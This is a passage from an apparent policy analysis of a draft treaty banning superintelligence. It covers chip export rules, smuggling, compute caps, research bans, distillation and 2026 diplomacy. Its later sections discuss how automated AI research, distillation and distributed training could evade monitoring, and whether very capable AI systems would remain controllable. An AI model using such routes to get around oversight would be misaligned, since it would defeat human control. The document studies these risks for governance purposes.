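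The new rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A supplier who knows that its chips will go to such a data centre needs a licence. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre later takes on such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres already serving them above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The bureau, citing the risk of diversion, also began requiring licences for chips bound for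 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies there.

The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so a Chinese company could rent about 758 of them without triggering this rule. By the arithmetic above, that many chips would reach the draft agreement's 10^24 cap in about 15 days. Even so, the new rule is the closest export law has come to the draft's Article VII, because it regulates how chips are used after they are sold.

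The rule may be changed or withdrawn. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. It had supported a bill to give it clearer authority over remote access, which suggests to WilmerHale that the bureau thought it might need a new law.

#### Smuggling

Licences do not stop buyers who lie, as the Alcolac shipments showed in the 1980s. In 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in early December. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he admitted some of the company's chips had ended up in China and said Nvidia had not known. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress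 over AI chip smuggling* adds that the company has developed software to help detect diverted chips. If the software works, it could also help with the draft's chip register, but it would depend on a company reporting on its own customers.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration, signed in mid-November 2026, sets up a shared security framework for AI supply chains among the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, quotes a definition of sensitive technology that covers goods, software and materials, as well as the "knowledge, components, and inputs used to produce them". The signatories will work together against theft and smuggling of technology that could pose a significant national security risk.

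This definition goes about as far upstream as one can, but the signatories want secure supplies and protection from economic coercion, not a ban on a product. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among them, although the leading maker of AI chips is Taiwanese and the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines is Dutch. American officials now use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so titles such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) do not refer to superintelligence in the sense of the October 2025 statement.

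The table compares the draft agreement with the American rules in force in December 2026.

| Object | Draft agreement | American export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, approval needed above 10^22 | No cap |
| Trained model | Inspectors may ask for copies from monitored runs | Entry for model weights removed |
| Use of chips | Continuous monitoring in declared sites | Licence for chips in data centres that rent large capacity to Chinese and some other companies |
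| AI chips | Register of every cluster above 16 H100s | Licence for China and many other destinations |
| High-bandwidth memory | Monitored from fabrication | New controls since December 2024 |
| Chipmaking machines | Sale only if the whole Council agrees | Controls since October 2022, widened later |

### Rivalry and prohibition

The American rules control many of the same items as the draft, but for a different reason. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI, in an economic and military struggle. The rules do not limit the size of American companies' own training runs. For Washington, they succeed if the United States stays ahead, whereas a ban on superintelligence succeeds only if nobody builds it, including the exporters.

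Unlike export law, which sorts buyers by nationality and risk of diversion, the draft sorts them by whether they accept monitoring. China would be a founding member, and chip sales to Chinese companies would have a presumption of approval because inspectors would be watching the chips. Sales to a non-member would be denied, even if it were a close American ally.

The terms governments accept for chip sales also show how current controls differ from a ban. The conditions on the H200 sales protected American supply and imposed a tariff, but they did not limit what the buyer could train. These conditions make sense if the aim is to keep a lead while earning money from a rival. They would make no sense under a ban, just as a tariff would not make it acceptable for members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to sell one another mustard gas.

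The export rules are therefore poor evidence that a ban would lead to controls on chips, since they were adopted without one. They do show that officials can define an AI chip, measure its performance and make exporters ask who the final user is. Scher and colleagues use the American performance measure in their definition of a cluster. A ban would start with much of this already in place, unlike the nuclear treaty in 1968.

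Rivalry can also make a ban harder to agree on. China sees the chip rules as an attempt to hold it back, and it may see a ban that relies on them the same way. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2026 for slower development and repeated his support for tighter chip controls, Beijing accused American AI companies of "malicious competition". A Chinese spokesperson, asked whether the San Francisco Declaration might affect a coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed groupings. Chip controls would have to bind the United States at least as visibly as China for China to accept them as part of a ban.

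### Chips and enriched uranium

Scher and colleagues repeatedly cite nuclear safeguards as a precedent, but they note that a precedent shows only that governments can set up such a system, not that it will work for AI. Uranium enrichment is a good comparison because, like computer chips, it has both permitted and forbidden uses.

The chip industry has fewer suppliers than the nuclear one had. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced processors need. Pakistan copied a centrifuge from stolen drawings, but copying a modern chip factory that way would be much harder. China already produces some notable AI chips through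 its own supply chain, however, so the concentration that would help enforce a ban may not last.

Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Nuclear controls have already faced this problem. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The draft proposes a similar arrangement for chips.

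Whether AI chips are easier to find than enrichment plants depends on how many are in one place. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs so much land and electricity that it is hard to hide, while the IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is. But sixteen chips fit in a server cabinet. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A threshold of half a million dollars' worth of chips would probably cover many more sites, including university laboratories and ordinary companies.

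Past use is also easier to detect in uranium than in chips. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment, and a swab from a wall can reveal work that ended years earlier. A chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run looks exactly like one that has answered customers' questions. The nearest equivalent to an enrichment level is the total computation used to train a model, but this describes past activity and leaves no mark on the hardware. Inspectors would need trustworthy logs or a constant presence, whereas nuclear inspectors can learn a good deal by weighing material later.

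Civil use is the biggest obstacle to controlling chips. If a state enriches uranium well beyond the level of reactor fuel, other states expect an explanation. Chips have no such threshold, because companies use even the most powerful ones for ordinary commercial products. Many more businesses depend on AI chips than on enrichment plants, and they would all have reason to object to inspections.

Permitted and forbidden uses of chips may also be getting harder to separate. Scher and colleagues argued that monitors could concentrate on training, because merely running the models of August 2025 did not seem to advance AI much. They warned that if this changed, monitors would also have to check what finished models were doing. By October 2026 The Straits Times was describing AI systems that had begun to improve themselves with minimal human help. If that description is accurate, a ban adopted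 now might also have to cover the everyday use of chips, which accounts for most of their commercial value.

Enriched uranium lasts longer than any treaty, so an undeclared stockpile is a lasting danger. AI chips usually work for only a few years, and a smuggled batch becomes much less important as it ages. But that is partly because newer chips are faster, and the draft would forbid research on better ones. If the ban worked, old chips might therefore matter for longer than they do today.

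### Whether monitoring helps agreement

AI chips are highly integrated in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, since companies, armies and intelligence agencies can all use the same clusters. Their distinguishability depends on what an inspector must tell apart. A large AI data centre is fairly easy to recognise, but an outsider cannot tell permitted training inside it from forbidden training. A treaty that only limited the number of large clusters might therefore resemble the agreements on warships and missile silos, which governments could check from outside. The draft's cap on training is closer to Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". Their data exclude chips, so neither comparison can be confirmed from them.

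Daley similarly places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, though they don't fit neatly with either. He considers an agreement milder than the draft. Under it, the United States and China could continue developing AI but would declare every training run above a certain size, so each would be warned if the other suddenly moved ahead.

Monitors might check a declaration by examining chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself. These data would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, which sites did secret work, and how a leading company organised its most valuable process. Even simple confirmations that each run was within the limit could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments. A government would also have to consider what a rival might learn by analysing the stored data with better AI years later.

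Coe and Vaynman had already shown that inspections can reveal too much. Daley adds that better technology may not solve this problem, because the tools that catch cheating also extract more secrets from the same data. The inspected government then supplies less data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and domestic opponents cite the uncertainty as proof that nobody can verify the deal. "A technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement," he writes.

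Nuclear history supports Daley's mechanism, but he has no model or data to show how strong the effect would be. AI data centres would probably reveal more about a country's other forces than West Germany's nuclear plants did, which strengthens his case. His argument is weaker if both governments fear superintelligence as much as the draft's authors do, since they might then accept a good deal of spying to prevent it. As Daley points out, a government that expects a lasting advantage from building superintelligence first has little reason to accept even perfect monitoring.

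Article VII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, such as the data centres of armed forces and intelligence agencies. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would be likely to sign without that concession, but these are also the sites where each would most suspect the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment might make the agreement look unfair. Their draft would also have the technical body pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered.

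Daley proposes nearly the opposite for joint monitoring. He wants a system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, limits how long anyone may keep the data, and lets the inspected side check what inspectors took away. He describes recent research that measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but whether the approach would work against a determined government remains, in his word, "conjecture". He also suggests that the two countries start testing monitoring methods before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, and it took two decades.

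## Would an AI ban reach algorithms and published research?

The same amount of computation can produce very different AI systems. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model it released in 2025, with about as much computation as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

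A cap on training computation, such as the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, does nothing about that difference. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research too, although they call such limits "controversial and normally a bad idea".

1. An AI system's capability depends on the computation that went into training it and on the quality of the method.
2. Methods keep improving, so a given capability takes less computation every year.
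3. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable systems each year, and clusters too small to need registration can also do more.
4. Governments cannot lower the limits forever, because they would end up monitoring ordinary computers.
5. A lasting ban therefore has to stop methods from improving.

### How fast the cap weakens

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year. A training job that needs N chips today then fits on one chip after

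t = ln N / ln r

years. For a job that needs sixteen chips, the draft's limit for an unregistered cluster, this gives about 2.5 years if r is 3 and 1.5 years if r is 6. The formula ignores memory, and a single chip may be too small to hold the model.

The figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also cites a 2024 study, gives a range of two to six. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, published a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That estimate measures how much less computation later developers need to match a capability that others have already reached.

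Researchers often make these estimates by picking a level of test performance and tracking the least training computation any model has used to reach it. Few companies publish their training computation, so a single pair of models can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would mean an absurd yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against taking this result at face value.

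Across the studies that Epoch AI collected, the error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some of the studies assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued could make one estimate up to nine times too fast. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests. The best guess in the essay is still ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and fifty.

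| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the figure | Time until a 16-chip job fits on one chip | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4 years | 8 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.5 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.5 years | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.2 years | 10^27 |
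| 16 times | Low end of MIRI's range | 1 year | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 60 times | High end of MIRI's range | 8 months | 2.2 × 10^29 |

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run at the draft's cap would match a 10^25 FLOP run in about two years. Even if efficiency only doubles each year, it would improve a thousandfold in ten years, which matters for a ban that may last decades.

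### Whether methods would improve under a cap

Some of this progress may depend on ever larger training runs, which a cap would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and the benefits of both changes grow with scale.

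If that is right, much of what looked like steady invention was a few ideas yielding larger gains as companies spent more on training. Under a cap those gains would stop growing, and the limits would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. But the study extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most 10^18. It also left out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Epoch AI credits much of the recent progress to better training data, and notes that models kept improving in a year when training computation grew little. A cap would not stop developers from improving their data.

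Developers also need large runs to learn which ideas work, because many ideas that improve small models don't work in large ones. The draft's training cap would rule out the largest of these tests, and its list of approved methods would rule out many smaller ones. Lawful progress would therefore slow even without a research ban. The research ban matters most against a developer who cheats or a government that leaves the agreement, since either could apply new methods at once. Better methods would shorten the breakout time, just as a stock of partly enriched uranium does.

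### Lowering the limits instead

Governments could lower the limits on training as methods improve. MIRI's *Summary* describes a quick way to do this, in which the head of the draft's technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), one of the draft's four authors, agrees that governments would have to lower the training cap as methods improved, but thinks this would fail once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous system.

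If the computation needed fell threefold each year, the limit for unregistered clusters would have to fall from sixteen chips to about five after one year and two after two years. According to the summary, an H100 chip is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. The limit would therefore reach ordinary PCs after about 3.5 to 4.6 years, or after two to three years if the computation needed fell sixfold each year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

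A cap far below the danger level would last longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring has to start large or expand over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, which is 10,000 times the draft's cap. If better methods cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, such a system would fit under the cap in about 8.4 years, and at a factor of ten each year it would fit in four.

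A wide margin between the cap and the danger level could therefore allow a pause of several years without any limits on research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. By this arithmetic, he is right only if the cap starts close to the danger level or methods improve at the fastest estimated rates. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, which makes their argument for research limits much stronger.

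Progress can also jump well ahead of its average rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would give governments little time to change the limits. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computation that no workable limit would catch it. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

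### What Articles VIII and IX restrict

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways to train a superintelligence across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or to evade the training limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips and their components
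- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

Chip research is on the list because hardware improves too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times more computation each year. Together with a threefold gain from methods, this would cut the cost of training a given system almost fourfold every year. More efficient chips also use less electricity, so a secret data centre would be easier to hide.

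Research on specific uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease, finding drugs or modelling the climate, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor *controlled* research and open it to review, and stop *prohibited* research. No member could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. The ban would cover all these activities so that a company could not avoid it by splitting the work, for instance by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The division could also redraw the boundaries as the field changed, so a lawful project might become unlawful halfway through.

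An earlier, broader version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It restricted any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of leading models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, in which systems learn from data. The later version restricts research into other kinds only if it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or weaken verification, and it allows small improvements. This spares more harmless work but creates a loophole, because gains of about 10% a month, none dramatic on its own, compound to a threefold gain over a year.

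Under Article IX, each government would assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, with the researcher's own government observing. Inspectors could also track these people's employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The earlier version would also have monitored researchers' "whereabouts".

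### How many people inspectors would have to follow

Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because few people can advance the leading systems. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six AI developers' publications about their models. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. They think the number critical to the work is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a leading model.

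About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. To stop improvements to today's leading systems, inspectors could concentrate on the few thousand people at the top companies. But a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers from any of these groups, using ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that such small efforts might escape notice.

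Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave before the draft came out. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may keep inspectors out of classified programmes. But a secret programme would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and other governments might notice if several of them disappeared from their usual jobs.

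Most of the people monitored would have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track researchers, but they expect worse from an unrestrained race, which might leave ten or fewer people in control of a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who already think superintelligence is likely.

### What earlier research controls covered

In his talk, Scher called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" because governments already forbid some kinds of research. His examples include the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, but these leave nearly all basic research free. Article VIII would restrict research more than any of the weapons treaties, because it would apply much earlier, to general methods that nobody had yet used to build anything dangerous.

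The draft also relies on the precedent of Restricted Data, the American category of nuclear secrets. Nuclear secrecy limits who may know something while the government continues the research, whereas Article VIII would try to prevent the discovery itself. Most AI researchers work for companies and universities, and much of what they know is already public. No government could recall the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, or the training code that people have copied around the world. At best, a ban could keep public methods near their present level.

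Nuclear secrets lasted longest where outsiders could not repeat the work. AI research is easier to repeat than nuclear weapons research but harder to repeat than encryption research. Testing an idea on a leading model takes thousands of chips, which governments can find, but a student with a few chips can test it on a small model.

Scher and colleagues also cite Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, to show that a government can control researchers by paying them well. Those engineers later designed American missiles, so the programme moved their research to another country without stopping it. The Asilomar pause on genetic experiments is a closer match because it stopped the work, but it was brief, whereas the draft's restrictions might last for decades.

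### Free speech and open code

It is unclear whether American courts would allow Article VIII. Scher notes that neither the *Progressive* case nor the encryption case set a binding precedent. A treaty would not settle the question, because it cannot override the US Constitution.

A ban on publishing and teaching would be the hardest part to defend, since it would block speech in advance. The government can more easily refuse to fund research or limit the size of training runs. Even so, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication as well as funding. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so making the restricted research unacceptable would discourage many of them.

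Researchers use the same open-source software, which anyone may read, change and share, to train a model that reads X-rays and a model that can discuss any subject. An engineer who made this software twice as fast would speed up the training of both, and the Research Controls division would have to decide whether the improvement was lawful.

Many developers also publish their models' weights. The largest open models are about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so a copy fits on a portable drive. The American export rule on model weights, since removed, did not apply to weights that anyone could download. Article VIII would need to be stricter than that rule if published weights or code revealed a prohibited method.

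### Separating safety from capability

Under the draft, governments might lift the ban once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ending the ban would therefore depend on safety research, which can also make AI more capable.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of a technique now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a system's outputs, and further training steers the system towards the kind they prefer. The researchers presented the technique partly as a safety measure. It later helped to make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers, and investors then put far more money into AI. Under Article VIII, officials would have had to decide in 2017 whether to allow the technique, before anyone knew what it would lead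 to.

Other safety work, such as testing an existing model for dangerous behaviour or finding ways to monitor chips, is easier to separate because it does not have to improve any model. The draft's technical body would itself work on better monitoring.

Some critics who share the fear of superintelligence think a research ban would badly slow safety work. They would let developers build somewhat more capable systems under strict control, so that researchers could study them and use them as assistants. Scher and colleagues answer that the first very capable systems may not be controllable, and that systems weak enough to be safe may not solve the hardest problems. The disagreement is about whether AI can be capable enough to do useful safety research while people can still control it. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, and the draft would prohibit some of the experiments that might provide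 it.

### What laboratories already withhold

AI companies already withhold some of their research. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a system that writes text, because it feared misuse. Two young researchers built a similar model that summer with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model delayed others by a few months at most, because they could repeat the work from public papers.

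OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training computation and training method. The company gave competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

Governments have mostly restricted AI hardware, but China has reportedly also tried to keep AI knowledge inside the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information.

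Companies still publish some research, including papers on topics that the draft might prohibit. Barnett points to work in 2026, from leading companies and smaller groups, on training models across many sites. Such methods could let developers avoid monitored data centres.

Companies can keep methods secret from rivals for a while, which makes limits on publication look more practical. This secrecy also makes a research ban harder to verify. Georgy Flerov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project when fission papers suddenly stopped appearing in journals, but an inspector could learn nothing from the absence of papers by a company that has published little for years.

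### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment records are useful only while people do the research. In 2026 AI systems were already doing part of it, and Barnett reports that companies are racing to automate AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested in 2025 that this work might be automated relatively early, because much of it is ordinary research and engineering.

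Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems did all AI research. Better software would produce better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. If each round came faster than the last, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly on existing chips, and limits on hardware would not prevent them.

Whether progress would speed up like this depends on how much each round of research achieves. If doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, progress accelerates. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. According to the essay, the need for large training runs will probably, though not certainly, prevent a runaway loop. A cap on training would strengthen that obstacle, which is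 a reason to keep the cap even if governments cannot stop the research.

A ban on research would then have to cover how people use existing models. The draft mostly avoids this by leaving people free to run old models. Barnett describes two ways to monitor use:

- **Inspecting the work.** Monitors would look for forbidden tasks, such as AI research, among everything the chips are doing. They would have to examine what customers ask for, and a program that speeds up training can look much like any other program.
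- **Approving the models.** Monitors would check that the chips run only models from an approved list. Customers could keep their work private, but the list would have to exclude any model good enough to automate AI research, which might rule out some of the most useful programming tools.

Either method would have to cover many more computers than a cap on training does. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few, which could be well below the draft's limit of sixteen chips for unregistered clusters. If a model that could automate AI research were available to download, inspectors could not find everyone using it.

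Barnett concludes that never training such a model would be far easier. In August 2026 he still considered existing systems safe to run under a ban. He also warns that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI development without human help, so governments might not recognise the first one that can.

### Distillation

Capability can also spread without any new research. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, a 2019 example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. At that ratio, a developer could distil a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen chips could perform in about two months. The ratio comes from a small model and may not hold for large ones. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled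 OpenAI's models.

A ban on publishing would not prevent distillation, because a developer needs only a copy of the stronger model's weights or an account with the company that runs it. The company would have to look for customers who collect answers in bulk, and those customers could spread their requests over many accounts. The training might need approval under Article IV, but inspectors would first have to find the computers doing it.

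Distillation lets a developer cheaply match an existing model, but it does not by itself produce a better model than the best one available to copy. It may also explain part of the recent fall in the computation needed to catch up with the leading systems, and that part of the decline would fade if nobody trained stronger models. Distillation is therefore a smaller threat to a ban on superintelligence than to a rule against spreading a dangerous model that already exists. It would become a serious threat to both if one of the models available to copy could do AI research by itself.

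## Keeping an AI ban narrow

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit training, chips, chip factories and research. They admit that countries would lose useful AI systems, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Other proposals restrict fewer precursors and accept a weakness in return.

### Two proposals that stop earlier

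*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty based on a limit on training computation. Members would prohibit any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues also chose two years later. Developers of systems trained with 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. Members would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they took.

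Among precursors, this treaty covers only existing chips. Members would report where large concentrations of advanced chips are, but they could keep designing better chips and inventing better methods. To compensate, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as methods improved.

If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the upper limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within about 6.3 years to keep pace. If it fell sixfold each year, the limit would have to drop that far within 3.9 years. One H100 chip that is busy half the time performs 10^21 low-precision operations in about twelve days. After a few years, members would therefore have to accept more capable systems or start regulating very small computers.

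Miotti's cap is stricter in one respect than the later draft by Scher and colleagues. It prohibits possessing and using a system above the limit as well as building one, while the later draft lets people keep running existing models. GPT-4 was already far above the limit, so members would have had to withdraw it under Miotti's cap.

Miotti also left most of the enforcement for later. Members would promise to negotiate "in good faith" about an agency to verify the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar promise about nuclear disarmament, and the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than fifty years later.

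Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international agency had found that the country met safeguards on large training runs. He modelled this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule on selling nuclear equipment.

The agreement covers few goods. Belfield and his colleagues estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take part at the start. These countries would first give each chip an identity number and a registry entry, then make each holder responsible for transferring it lawfully, and finally require security features on the chip itself. One feature would check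 a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Countries that refused the safeguards would lose access to new chips, and their old ones would soon be outdated.

Belfield's agreement would not ban superintelligence. Members could train larger and larger systems under supervision, and he suggests that the United States and its allies might run the biggest projects together. The agreement would restrain non-members much more than members.

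Belfield expects some countries to smuggle chips, build their own or look for methods that need fewer. Critics might also say his agreement creates an unfair divide like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and China might see it as another hostile measure. Belfield answers that the export controls in force when he wrote cut China off completely, whereas his agreement offers it a way to regain access. Since then, Washington has licensed sales of H200 chips to China without requiring any safeguards on training.

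| Proposal | Furthest control upstream | What it gives up by stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | None before the finished system | Any means of catching a breach in time |
| 2023 compute cap | Reports on large concentrations of chips | Control over better methods, so the limits must keep falling |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Any firm limit on what approved countries build |
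| 2025 draft agreement | Chip factories, chip design and AI research | Little in coverage, but members lose much of their freedom to act |

### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments talked about AI risks much more in 2026 than before, but none of their joint statements limited what anyone may build. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for more oversight. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI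 systems cross "capability thresholds".

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call binds nobody, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, did, but the Call does not mention chips. A meeting held after a system crossed a threshold would also come after someone had built it.

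A few days later Xi Jinping visited Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the main result on AI, a line of communication between the two governments for AI incidents. They also began a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Tribune's opinion column *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the telephone link between Washington and Moscow after 1963. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident was, but Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident. In mid-November the two governments still had to settle the details, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

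Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a regional summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly hour-long meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its rules on renting chips abroad, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

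The most specific result in Shenzhen concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans to take part in all military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

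If the two governments keep this understanding, it is a narrow ban of the oldest kind, which prohibits an act of war but does not restrict the technology, like the Geneva Protocol. It is also very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

### Who supports a ban

As of December 2026, support for a ban comes mainly from scientists, campaigners and the wider public, tens of thousands of whom signed the October 2025 statement. A few politicians have joined them. In late November, Democratic US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new versions of their most powerful models.

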